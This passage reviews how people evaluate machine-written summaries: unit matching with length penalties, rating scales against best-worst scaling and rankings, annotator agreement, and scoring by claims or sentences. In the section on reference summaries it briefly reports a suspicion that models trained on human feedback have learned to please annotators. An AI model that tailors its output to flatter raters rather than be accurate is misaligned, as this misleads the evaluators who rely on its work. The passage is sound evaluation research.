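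Annotators on Mechanical Turk then decided whether each system summary contained each unit, with the reference available for context. The resulting collection, RoSE, covers 500 test articles from CNN/DailyMail, 500 from XSum and 500 chat dialogues from SamSum, with three annotators per summary. It is much larger than the usual rating study, so it is better able to detect small differences between systems. A CNN/DailyMail reference yielded about 11 units on average and an XSum reference about 5.

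The basic score is the share of units found:

f = matched units / all units.

A summary that contains three of five units scores 0.60. The score measures only recall, the first half of relevance, so a system can never lose by writing more. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues therefore also calculate a score with a length penalty:

penalised score = f × exp(min(0, (1 − |s|/|r|) / a)).

Here |s| and |r| are the numbers of words in the summary and the reference, and smaller values of a make the penalty harsher. Suppose the summary has 70 words, the reference has 55 and a is 1. Then 1 − 70/55 is −0.27, exp(−0.27) is 0.76, and the score falls from 0.60 to 0.46. If the summary is no longer than the reference, the minimum is 0 and exp(0) is 1, so there is no penalty.

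For each dataset, the researchers chose the value of *a* that removed the correlation between score and length. The values were 2 for CNN/DailyMail, 5 for XSum and 0.5 for SamSum. The example summary would score 0.52, 0.57 or 0.35 depending on the dataset, so penalised scores are not comparable between datasets.

The penalty also changes the ranking of systems. Of the 12 systems that Liu, Fabbri and colleagues compared on CNN/DailyMail, GSum wrote the longest summaries, at 78 words on average, and GLOBAL the shortest, at 56. Without the penalty, GSum came second with 44.5 per cent of units matched and GLOBAL came last with 36.4 per cent. With it, GSum came fourth with a score of 34.9 and GLOBAL came fifth with 34.1, so the gap between them shrank from 8.1 points to 0.8.

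Length is a crude guide to whether a summary contains only important points, since a length penalty treats padding the same as a useful fact that the reference omits. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (Sood, Gardiner and Condell, 2026) measures this directly for meeting minutes. Annotators check whether the machine's minutes cover each fact in the reference, then decide whether the reference's writer thought each fact in the machine's minutes worth recording. If the reference does not mention the length of the meeting, "the meeting lasted two hours" is not salient, even if it is true. Two annotators who labelled 741 facts for coverage, salience or support in the transcript agreed well, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.84. Their agreement shows that annotators can judge salience consistently, although the judgement still depends on what one minute-taker chose to record.

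### Four methods, two different rankings

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues also tested whether simpler questions lead to the same results as unit matching. They took 100 of the CNN/DailyMail articles, with summaries from all 12 systems, and had annotators from the same pool of workers give scores from 1 to 5 in three ways:

- Without the source, annotators imagined the text as a summary of a longer news article and rated how good it was.
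- Against the source, they rated how well it captured the article's key points, considering whether it contained all the important aspects and only those.
- Against the reference, they rated how similar the information in the two summaries was, whatever the wording.

Each summary received three ratings of each kind. The correlations in the table compare the systems' average scores. A value of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one rises as the other falls.

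| Method | Krippendorff's alpha | Correlation with ratings against the source | Correlation with summary length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating without the source | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Rating against the source | 0.22 | – | 0.88 |
| Rating against the reference | 0.27 | −0.25 | −0.55 |
| Unit matching with length penalty | 0.75 | −0.09 | −0.30 |

The ratings against the source and the ratings against the reference should both measure relevance, but systems that scored well on one did not tend to score well on the other. This does not establish an inverse relationship, because with only 12 systems, a correlation of −0.25 is compatible with true values from about −0.7 to 0.4. The correlation of 0.93 is much more precise, with a range of roughly 0.75 to 0.98.

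Unit matching had by far the highest agreement, although its alpha comes from the whole RoSE collection and the others come from the 100 articles. Agreement was probably higher because annotators made small yes-or-no decisions. Using a reference cannot alone explain the result, because annotators who rated whole summaries against the same references agreed barely more than those who used the source.

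### Relevance or general appeal

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues warn that annotators asked to rate relevance may instead have expressed preferences they would have had without reading the article. They looked more closely at four annotators who had each rated about 20 articles. On average, an annotator's ratings with the source correlated at 0.40 with their own ratings without it, but at only 0.19 with other people's ratings with the source.

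Annotators who favoured longer summaries were often favouring more complete ones, because the longer summaries in this study tended to contain more of the important points. Across the 12 systems, the correlation between average length and the unit score before the penalty is about 0.76. The penalty removes the part of the unit score that goes with length, so the low correlation between penalised unit scores and ratings against the source is partly a result of the penalty itself. Length doesn't fully explain the correlation between ratings with and without the source, which is still about 0.74 when length is held constant.

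A reader can also recognise some unimportant content without seeing the source. Anyone familiar with local news would guess that D misses the main news, so a rating made without the source may reflect relevance as well as style. The results for the four annotators have a similar weakness, because both sets of each person's ratings depend on that person's view of what matters in the news. Kryściński and colleagues' experiment shows how much such views differ.

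The experiment shows that reading the article made little difference to how these annotators ranked the systems. It doesn't show whether they ignored relevance or could judge it well enough from the summary alone. To find out, researchers would need fluent summaries of unimportant points. The 12 systems probably produced few of these, because all were built to summarise news.

### When the reference is the weaker summary

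Unit matching depends less on annotators' tastes, but it measures relevance only if the reference is a good summary. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues had annotators rate both the references and summaries from four models, including GPT-3, a large language model which they did not train on this dataset.

| Summary by | Without the source | Against the source | Against the reference | Unit score, no penalty |
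|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 0.37 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 0.43 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 0.30 |
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 0.27 |
| Human reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – |

GPT-3 ranked first when annotators judged summaries against the source and last when they judged them against the reference. The references got the lowest ratings, as they did for informativeness in Soetedjo and colleagues' study. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues suspect that models trained on human feedback have learned to please annotators. The annotators may also have been right to rate the references poorly.

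One of their examples supports the second reading. In a football match, Arsenal's goalkeeper collided with Chelsea's Oscar. According to the reference, Chelsea got no penalty, and Oscar went off at half-time and was replaced by Didier Drogba. BRIO's summary matched seven of the reference's nine units and GPT-3's matched three, yet annotators using the source preferred GPT-3's summary by 4.00 to 3.33. Both systems reported that Oscar might have had concussion, but this did not raise either one's unit score because the injury is not in the reference. The unit "Oscar is Brazilian" counted as much as the fact that Chelsea got no penalty.

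Some reference summaries are defective. Kryściński and colleagues found stray links, placeholder text and similar noise in about 4 per cent of the references in CNN/DailyMail's test set. One, about the footballer Michael Carrick, ends with an advertisement for a story about his team's Christmas party. XSum's references contain unsupported details, and a system earns credit for repeating them.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues accept that references are not always a gold standard. They argue that a dataset's references can define a specific task, such as writing a summary of a certain length and kind, and that researchers should use them only for that purpose. On this view, a system with a high unit score selects the points that the dataset's writers would have selected, which may not be the points that matter to readers.

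### Relevance in long documents

The case for trusting the reference is stronger for long documents. Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022), in *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, studied scientific papers and government reports averaging more than 6,000 tokens. They scored relevance as the percentage of the reference's main ideas that a summary contained, reasoning that a document's author is arguably the best person to summarise it. Three annotators judged 408 summaries, with an agreement (alpha) of 0.59.

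The important points of these documents are also harder to find. In the news articles that Kryściński and colleagues studied, nearly 60 per cent of the sentences that annotators chose as important were in the first third of the article. Koh and colleagues traced the ideas in the reference summaries back to the documents and found that a system reading only the first 1,000 tokens would miss about 80 per cent of the source material for those ideas.

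Koh and colleagues gave some models the opening of the document and others sentences picked from the whole text for their overlap with the reference summary. The picked sentences were a large hint about what to include. Models that received them generally scored higher for relevance but often lower for factual consistency. Koh and colleagues think this happened because the sentences did not form a coherent text, so the models connected them wrongly. A system can thus improve on one property while getting worse on the other, and a single score for overall quality would hide the change.

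Koh and colleagues also report that ROUGE was the best automatic measure of relevance, with correlations of 0.29 for the papers and 0.53 for the reports, whereas Kryściński and colleagues had found only 0.07 for news. Koh and colleagues suggest that the formal language of long documents makes word overlap more informative. The wording of the question is another likely cause, since Koh and colleagues' annotators compared summaries with the reference, as ROUGE does, while Kryściński and colleagues' annotators compared them with the source. In RoSE, where the articles and systems were the same throughout, ROUGE-1 had a rank correlation of 0.84 with ratings against the reference and −0.21 with ratings against the source.

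### A study in which people outscored the models

When annotators rate summaries against the source, machine-written or longer summaries do not always score higher. In a 2026 study that also covered faithfulness, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues asked annotators to rate informativeness, meaning whether each summary captured the points that a knowledgeable reader would consider essential. The instructions described what scores of 1, 3 and 5 meant, and annotators rated conciseness separately. Across five datasets, the human references scored higher for informativeness than the summaries of all five current language models, although the references were shorter relative to their sources. Alpha for informativeness was between 0.75 and 0.84, far above the 0.22 in RoSE.

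The references may have been better than CNN/DailyMail's. They included editors' synopses of novels and official summaries of European Union laws. To check that seeing these references in training had not helped or hurt the models, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues also had people write 120 new summaries from the same detailed instructions as the models. These scored even higher, beating the models' average by 0.39 to 0.51 points, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.34 to 0.45 for the original references to the same sources.

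The annotators also differed from those in RoSE. Only 167 of 787 candidates passed a test that required their ratings to track an expert's, so alpha was high partly because the annotators were selected for sharing the experts' view of what matters. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that the question put to annotators also matters, since earlier studies that found language models equal or superior to people often asked for a single overall preference, in which fluency can outweigh content. Because the references, the annotators and the question all differed from RoSE's, it is unclear from the study which of them reversed the result. The study also did not include ratings made without the source, so there is no direct way to check how far general appeal influenced the scores.

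## Rating scales, rankings and best-worst choices

The table shows how an annotator might answer the same question in six formats. The question is how factually consistent summaries A to D are with the Harwick item. A and D contain no errors, C adds a county and B has the wrong people voting.

| Format | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
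| Rating from 1 to 10 | 10 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Full ranking, no ties | 1st | 4th | 3rd | 2nd |
| Pairwise choices won, a tie counting as half | 2.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Best-worst scaling | Best | Worst | – | – |

The yes-or-no format treats C's extra county and B's false vote alike. Ratings separate them, and a 10-point scale also lets annotators place C closer to A than to B. Ratings are the usual choice for evaluating machine-written text of all kinds. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies used Likert-type ratings.

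In the other three formats, annotators compare the summaries with each other. This annotator thinks A and D are equally consistent, but a ranking without ties has to put one first. Pairwise choices can allow ties, but the number of pairs grows quickly. For n summaries it is n(n − 1)/2, which is 6 for four summaries and 45 for ten. Researchers can also work out pairwise results from full rankings. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had annotators rank six summaries of each source, which gave 15 pairs per ranking.

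Best-worst scaling needs only two choices per set. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) point out in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* that two choices among four items determine the order within five of the six pairs. Here, A ranks above the other three, and C and D both rank above B. The choices don't show whether D is better than C, although D is accurate and C is not. This matters less with several annotators, because some of them will pick D as the best.

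### The best-worst score

Researchers usually turn best-worst choices into scores by counting:

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown.

Suppose ten annotators see the four summaries:

| Summary | Times best | Times worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |
| B | 0 | 9 | −0.9 |

The same formula gives a system's score. If three annotators judge its summaries of 100 articles and choose them as best 120 times and as worst 45 times, the system scores (120 − 45)/300, or 0.25. Scores run from −1 to 1.

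Much of the case for best-worst scaling comes from Kiritchenko and Mohammad's experiment on single words and short phrases. Crowd workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English terms were, either by rating them on a nine-point scale or by picking the most positive and most negative of four terms. The researchers then split each method's answers in half and measured how well the two halves agreed on the order of the terms. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with about 30 per cent as many answers as ratings needed.

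This comparison counts one best-worst answer as equal to one rating, although each best-worst answer requires the annotator to consider four terms and make two choices. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure the difference in effort. The saving may also differ for summaries, where much of the work is reading the article.

### What the points on a scale mean

An annotator who gives summary C a 3 needs some idea of what a 3 is. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, labelled their five points "Very Poor", "Poor", "Barely Acceptable", "Good" and "Very Good", which leaves annotators to decide how serious an error makes a summary poor. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues described three of the points instead. In shortened form, their descriptions (or anchors) for two of the four properties were:

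| Score | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several claims are false or impossible to verify | Misses most of the key points |
| 3 | Mostly accurate, with one or two imprecise or weakly supported statements | Covers the most important points but omits several secondary details |
| 5 | Every claim is accurate and either supported or verifiable | Covers all the major points and the key supporting details |

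Annotators used 2 and 4 for summaries that fell between the descriptions. For informativeness, D deserves a 1 because it leaves out the closure. A reports the closure, the month and the planned appeal but omits the vote count and the repair bill, so it deserves about a 3.

The faithfulness descriptions are harder to apply to B, whose single claim is wrong. A score of 1 is for summaries with several bad claims, and a score of 3 is for mostly accurate ones, so one annotator might give B a 1 and another a 2. The descriptions suit summaries of several sentences better than XSum's single-sentence summaries.

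The high agreement in this study may be due more to how the annotators were selected than to these descriptions. To test this directly, researchers could give the same summaries to two groups of similar annotators and show the descriptions to only one group.

Zhou and colleagues tried a different aid in their study of financial reports. Annotators answered a checklist of yes-or-no criteria before giving a rating from 1 to 5. On the question with the best agreement, ratings matched exactly in 74.8 per cent of cases and came within one point in 80.6 per cent. When annotators disagreed, they therefore usually differed by two points or more, possibly because a single different answer on the checklist changed the rating substantially.

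### Three faults of ratings

Ratings of factual consistency often bunch at the top of the scale. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had three experts rate summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 1 to 5. Twelve of the 17 systems they list averaged above 4.8 for consistency, including BART at 4.94 and T5 at 4.93. This leaves little room to tell the good systems apart, and changing one rating out of 300 could close the gap between BART and T5. The high scores may still be accurate, since extractive systems, which copy sentences from the article and so should be consistent with it, averaged 4.97 to 4.99.

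Annotators also use different parts of the scale. In a study of aesthetic judgements, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), individual annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10 to 81 per cent. A harsh annotator who rates every system's summary of an article lowers all the systems' scores about equally, but one who sees mostly one system's summaries makes that system look worse than it is. Comparative formats avoid differences in harshness, but annotators still differ in how often they call a tie, which ranged from 0 to 26 per cent of pairs in the same study.

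The third fault is that an overall impression can bias every rating. One summary in SummEval described a Buckingham Palace guard's fall accurately but repeated itself and included "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. Crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8, perhaps because the clumsy wording made the facts seem less accurate. Fabbri and colleagues found that crowd workers tended to give similar ratings for all four properties, and suggest that overall quality may have biased each one. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2026) shows that language models that rate summaries have the same weakness. In that study, one model marked a summary down for relevance partly because it lacked "a clear narrative flow".

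Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues told annotators to judge each property independently. Asking about each property in a separate task is more expensive, but *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* reports that it makes the ratings less correlated. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a contest for systems that turn data into sentences, in which annotators rated overall quality and naturalness in separate tasks. They saw the data only when rating overall quality. Researchers could likewise hide the source from annotators who rate a summary's fluency, but anyone judging consistency still has to see the summary's style.

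### Ranking against rating for coherence and repetition

Steen and Markert compared ratings on a seven-point scale with full rankings without ties. They asked about coherence and unnecessary repetition, which annotators can judge without the source, so their results do not directly show which format is better for consistency or relevance.

The study used 100 CNN/DailyMail articles with five summaries of each, one of them the reference. The articles were divided into 20 blocks of five. Three annotators judged all 25 summaries in each block, and nobody judged more than one block. Each version of the study therefore had 60 annotators and 1,500 judgements. This design spreads the work over many people, but everyone who judges an article still sees all the systems' summaries of it.

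In the table, alpha measures agreement about individual summaries, and split-half reliability measures how closely the systems' average scores match between two halves of the judgements.

| Question | Format | Krippendorff's alpha | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Rating | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Coherence | Ranking | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetition | Rating | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetition | Ranking | 0.18 | 0.91 |

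Ranking was more reliable for coherence, where the ratings were fairly well spread out. For repetition, most ratings were 7, which meant no repetition. Steen and Markert suspect that annotators who had to rank several summaries without repetition put them in an arbitrary order, and some annotators complained that the summaries were hard to rank.

The choice of format affected the systems' averages less than it affected scores for individual summaries, since every split-half figure was above 0.9. The choice would matter more with fewer judgements. Ranking also took annotators less time, so it gave reliable results for coherence with less effort. For repetition, it became as reliable as rating only after additional annotation.

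### Best-worst scaling against ratings for factual consistency

Tang and colleagues used a similar block design to test the formats on factual consistency. They sampled 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 100 from XSum, with summaries by four systems: BART, PEGASUS, ProphetNet and BERTSUM. Each of the 20 blocks per dataset contained five articles and their 20 summaries, and three Mechanical Turk workers judged each block.

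Some annotators rated every summary, while others picked the most and least consistent of the four. The best-worst instructions required a choice even if annotators found the summaries equally consistent.

Tang and colleagues also tested a modified version of each format: a 10-point rating scale and a weighted form of best-worst scaling. In the weighted form, annotators also rated the difference between the best and worst summaries on a three-point scale, so a choice between a flawless summary and a false one could count for more than a choice between two of similar quality.

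| Format | CNN/DailyMail: alpha | CNN/DailyMail: split-half | XSum: alpha | XSum: split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Weighted best-worst | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

On CNN/DailyMail, five-point ratings were too unreliable to rank the systems. Ten-point ratings were only slightly better, but best-worst choices were far more reliable. On XSum, all four formats worked about equally well. BART came first in every format with published averages, but the order below it varied. On CNN/DailyMail, for example, BERTSUM came second with ten-point ratings and last with best-worst choices.

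The researchers also looked for the faults Kiritchenko and Mohammad had described. To see whether annotators used the same part of the scale, they divided the overlap between two annotators' ranges by the full range the two covered. If one annotator uses 2 to 4 and another uses 3 to 5, the overlap is 1 point out of 3, or 0.33. For five-point ratings, the average was 0.67 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.88 on XSum. XSum's summaries varied more in quality, which may have led annotators to use more of the scale.

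The three annotators failed to agree unanimously on 88 per cent of CNN/DailyMail summaries with five-point ratings, compared with 75 per cent with best-worst choices. This comparison is biased towards best-worst scaling, because a summary can only be best, worst or neither. Three annotators making best-worst choices at random would fail to agree unanimously on only about 84 per cent of summaries.

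Individual annotators were not consistent over time either. A week after the first round, 43 workers rated their summaries again without having expected to. Their 860 second ratings differed from the first by an average of 0.92 points on a five-point scale. The spread of scores in the study implies that two unrelated ratings would differ by roughly 1.1 points on CNN/DailyMail and 1.5 on XSum, so a worker's first rating was a weak guide to the second. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's workers were steadier. They changed 37 per cent of their repeated ratings, by an average of 1.27 points on a longer scale. Tang and colleagues give no such figure for best-worst choices, so it is unclear whether those would have been more stable.

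### Why the best format depends on how close the systems are

Random shifts in individual ratings partly cancel when researchers average hundreds of them. The remaining error matters only when systems have similar scores. On CNN/DailyMail, the average ratings on a five-point scale were 4.02 for BART, 3.89 for PEGASUS, and 3.86 for both BERTSUM and ProphetNet. On XSum, BERTSUM averaged 2.79, well below the other three, which averaged between 3.29 and 3.43.

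A simple formula shows the effect. Let V be the variance (a measure of spread) of the systems' true averages, and let E be the variance that chance adds to each average in one half of the data. Split-half reliability is then roughly

V / (V + E).

Both quantities can be estimated from the averages and standard deviations that Tang and colleagues published, with 150 judgements per system in each half. The estimates are rough because they rest on the assumptions that the judgements are independent and that the published averages are the true ones.

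| Dataset and format | V | E | Estimated reliability | Reported reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, rating 1–5 | 0.0055 | 0.0068 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| CNN/DailyMail, best-worst | 0.056 | 0.0076 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| XSum, rating 1–5 | 0.084 | 0.012 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| XSum, best-worst | 0.098 | 0.0074 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| XSum without BERTSUM, rating 1–5 | 0.0050 | 0.012 | 0.29 | – |
| XSum without BERTSUM, best-worst | 0.027 | 0.0077 | 0.78 | – |

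On CNN/DailyMail, the two formats have about the same amount of noise, but the best-worst scores are much further apart. Best-worst scaling makes annotators choose between two summaries they would both rate 5, so a slight advantage can show up in the score. On XSum, ratings did well largely because one system, BERTSUM, was clearly worse than the rest. Without it, the estimated reliability of ratings falls to 0.29, while that of best-worst scaling stays fairly high. A researcher comparing only the other three systems would have had good reason to prefer best-worst scaling on XSum too.

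These results seem to conflict with Steen and Markert's finding that rating works better when many summaries are alike. In their study, however, the systems' average ratings for repetition ranged from 4.88 to 6.14. Many summaries of the same article were equally free of repetition, but some systems repeated themselves more often than others. With ratings, annotators could mark down the repetitive summaries and give the others equal scores, while full rankings added a lot of arbitrary ordering. A best-worst question requires fewer arbitrary choices than a full ranking of five summaries, but neither study tested it on repetition.

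Reliability also doesn't show how annotators broke ties. If two summaries are both accurate, an annotator who must name the more consistent one may pick the more fluent or more detailed one. Annotators who share those tastes will agree with each other, and the system whose style they prefer will appear more faithful. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposes a related hypothesis, that readers are more likely to believe a statement when it sounds confident. Tang and colleagues' high figures for CNN/DailyMail could therefore partly reflect a shared preference for something other than consistency. One way to check would be to compare the best-worst choices with errors that experts marked in the same summaries.

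### What comparisons leave out

A comparative format cannot show that all the summaries are bad. If four summaries all misreport the result of a vote, annotators still have to choose one as the most consistent. Each best-worst answer contains one best and one worst choice, so when every set includes all the systems, the systems' best-minus-worst scores add up to zero however good or bad the summaries are.

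Tang and colleagues' results show how much information about absolute quality best-worst choices lose. The four systems' five-point ratings averaged 3.91 on CNN/DailyMail and 3.22 on XSum, in line with the many hallucinations that other studies had found in XSum summaries. The best-worst scores, which they report on a different scale from the counting formula's, averaged 3.25 on both datasets. Weighting the choices would show how far apart the best and worst summaries were, but not whether the best was acceptable.

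A comparative score also depends on which other systems are in the study. Adding a very weak system raises the other systems' scores, because annotators can easily choose its summary as the worst. Scores from studies with different systems are therefore not comparable.

Some formats combine the two approaches. *RankME* (2018) asked for relative judgements on a continuous scale and found the results more consistent than traditional ratings. According to Steen and Markert, summarisation researchers had not widely adopted this method by 2021. A simpler option is to collect both kinds of answer, as Wang and colleagues did. They suggest that ties, which a forced choice would have hidden, were common on XSum because its short summaries are hard to tell apart.

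Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues asked annotators to rate summaries on four properties, then rank them overall without ties. Annotators ranked the human-written summary above each model's summary 66 to 90 per cent of the time. The human-written summaries were also rated higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher for coherence.

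## Judging whole summaries, sentences or single claims

An annotator who gives one consistency score to a long summary has to check every statement in it and then decide how much the errors matter together. The data contain only the score, so a 3 out of 5 could mean one serious error, four trivial ones or a check that stopped halfway. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by asking annotators to judge smaller units and then combining the judgements using a stated rule.

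Annotators who give a single verdict may also apply a different rule from the one the researchers intended. Under most definitions, one unsupported statement makes a summary inconsistent. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether existing verdicts follow that rule. They took summaries from four collections that annotators had already judged as a whole and had five language models judge each sentence. They then compared the annotators' verdicts with the lowest sentence score (0 if any sentence fails) and with the average. The verdicts correlated better with the average for all five models on two collections, and for three of the five models on the other two.

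The models' own mistakes could produce this pattern, because one false alarm changes the lowest score completely and the average only a little. Zhang and colleagues checked samples by hand and calculated that the models erred too rarely to explain it. But of the two collections that gave clear results, one includes many texts that are not summaries, and the other has stray website text in its summaries. The manual review of individual errors is stronger evidence. It examined 78 sentences that all five models had rejected, from summaries that annotators had passed as faithful, and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. The review could not show whether the annotators had missed these errors or had noticed and tolerated them.

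### From units back to a score

Take one more invented summary of the Harwick item:

> F: The council has voted 7 to 4 to close the Mill Street pool in April. Repairs would have cost £2 million, and campaigners plan to appeal.

F contains five claims: the council voted to close the pool, the vote was 7 to 4, the closure is in April, repairs would have cost £2 million, and campaigners plan to appeal. Only the month is wrong. The score for that error depends on whether annotators judge the whole summary, each sentence or each claim.

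| Unit | Units in F | Units without an error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word, with errors marked as spans | 26 | 25 | 96% |
| Claim | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Clause | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Sentence | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Whole summary, any error makes it inconsistent | 1 | 0 | 0% |

If each unit scores 1 when the source supports it and 0 otherwise, the first four rows give the average score and the last gives the minimum.

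Scoring systems by their share of supported claims can rank them in the opposite order to scoring them by their share of fully consistent summaries. Suppose one system makes a single error in each of ten five-claim summaries, while another writes five perfect summaries and five with four errors each. The first system has 80 per cent of its claims supported but no fully consistent summary. The second has 60 per cent of its claims supported, and half its summaries are fully consistent.

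The effect of length also depends on the rule. If each claim has a 95 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, a five-claim summary is free of errors 77 per cent of the time and a twenty-claim summary only 36 per cent. The average over claims does not fall with length in this way, but a system can raise it by padding a summary with correct claims. Adding "The pool opened in 1968" to F raises its score from 80 to 83 per cent.

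With several annotators, the result also depends on whether researchers combine the judgements before or after scoring the summary. If three people each reject a different one of F's five claims, their individual scores average 80 per cent, but a majority vote on each claim gives 100 per cent. Subbiah and colleagues took the majority vote on each sentence and then applied the strict rule, so a story summary counted as unfaithful when at least two of three annotators had rejected the same sentence.

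### The LongEval experiments

In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) surveyed 162 papers that tested systems on datasets with summaries averaging at least 150 words. Of these, 101 had no human evaluation and 17 had it only for short summaries, so 73 per cent had none for long ones. Of the remaining 44, 37 used judgements of whole summaries and 6 used finer units. Only 12 reported agreement between annotators.

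The researchers then compared the two approaches on 120 summaries, some written by people and some by machines. Half of the material came from SQuALITY, a set of science fiction stories with summaries, and half from PubMed, a set of biomedical articles with their abstracts. The sentences held too much information to judge as single units, so the researchers split them into clauses at conjunctions and punctuation. Three annotators judged whether each clause was supported. For the whole-summary scores, they reused existing ratings from 1 to 100 for the story summaries and collected new ratings on a five-point scale for the article summaries.

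The table shows how far three annotators' scores for the same summary typically spread, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

| Summaries | One rating per summary | Average over clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with long copied passages blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The well-known drop from 18.5 to 6.8 is the largest of the three, and for the stories, different people made the two kinds of judgement. Some of the drop is also arithmetic. A one-point disagreement on a five-point scale is worth at least 20 points out of 100, whereas averaging many yes-or-no answers lets individual errors cancel out. Two annotators who each reject a different 4 of 20 clauses both give a score of 80, with no spread, although they disagree about every error.

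Annotators' mistakes on single clauses can cancel out in the totals, which helps when comparing systems. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, and the clause judgements gave narrower confidence intervals for the systems' scores. Identifying which statements are wrong requires annotators to agree on individual clauses, which the spread of the totals does not measure.

Clause judgements take longer, so Krishna and colleagues tested having each annotator judge only a random half of each summary's clauses. The resulting ranking of summaries correlated with the ranking from the full set at a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings. Some of this correlation is automatic because the half is part of the full set. The spread between annotators rose by 30 to 40 per cent. The shortcut also becomes riskier as systems improve, because if only one of 20 clauses is wrong,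 an annotator who sees half of them has an even chance of missing it.

The last experiment tested whether highlighting relevant passages in the source helps. The researchers altered 50 clauses from human-written story summaries by changing a name or negating a statement, and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones.

| Highlighting | Accuracy | Agreement (kappa) | Seconds per clause | Seconds per clause, first five |
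|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41.4 | 115.6 |
| Chosen by software | 92% | 0.64 | 48.2 | 84.6 |
| Chosen by the researchers | 92% | 0.63 | 40.4 | 60.4 |

Even hand-picked passages did not improve accuracy. They saved time at the start, but annotators soon knew the story well enough to manage without them. In a follow-up questionnaire, annotators said that the highlights helped most when a summary was nearly a copy of the source, and that they had to read the whole document anyway. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) nevertheless describes an annotation tool with automatic highlighting, because finding the evidence took its annotators the most time. The LongEval timings suggest that highlighting would save time mainly when people judge only a few statements per source.

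These results apply less to news. An XSum summary contains only two or three clauses, so there is little to gain from splitting it.

### Units smaller than a sentence

Judging sentences does not fully solve the problem of hidden weighing, because a sentence can contain several claims. Zhang and colleagues split sentences that people had already judged and found about five claims in each. The human verdicts again followed the average score of the claims more closely than the lowest score. In one sentence that had passed, sales-tax collection had risen by 40 per cent, whereas in the source it had risen to 40 per cent, from 32 per cent a year earlier. The manual check was small, though, and confirmed an error in only 9 of 20 suspect sentences.

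Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, split text more finely, into question-and-answer pairs that each cover one relation between an event and something involved in it. In their example, a summary mentions an inquest into the death of "a man who died of measles", but the source left the cause of death open. The single claim "The man died of measles" is wrong, but it splits into a correct pair, "Who died? A man", and a wrong one, "How someone died? From measles". The whole summary scored 7 out of 12 with pairs and 1 out of 5 with claims.

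Mechanical Turk workers judged these question-answer pairs for 74 summaries of XSum articles in which earlier annotators had marked the unsupported words. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.72, compared with 0.35 for the earlier word marking. The workers had received training and continuing feedback, and rejecting one name automatically rejected every pair that had it as the answer, which may have raised agreement. The workers also reported errors in ten summaries that the earlier annotators had left unmarked, and inspection confirmed errors in seven of them.

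Marking spans, as Maynez and colleagues did, requires annotators to decide whether there is an error and where it begins and ends. Annotators also disagree about boundaries when they are looking for evidence instead of errors. In *MAPLE*, a paper on summaries of melanoma trials, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) report that two annotators agreed well on which source sentences were relevant (kappa = 0.80), but the exact phrases they marked had an overlap of only 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1.

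### FEQA's decision tree

A unit can also be too garbled to judge. In a pilot study, Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, found that annotators often disagreed about whether sentences such as "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3" were faithful. They therefore arranged the questions as a decision tree:

1. Without the source, does the sentence make sense? If not, the annotation stops. If so, is it grammatical, or does it have minor problems?
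2. Does the source support the sentence?
3. If not, is the information absent from the source, or does it conflict with the source?

Of the earlier Harwick summaries, C, which adds the county, ends at "absent", and B, which gets the voters wrong, ends at "conflict". The sentence "The pool voted council have closing in repairs" stops at the first question.

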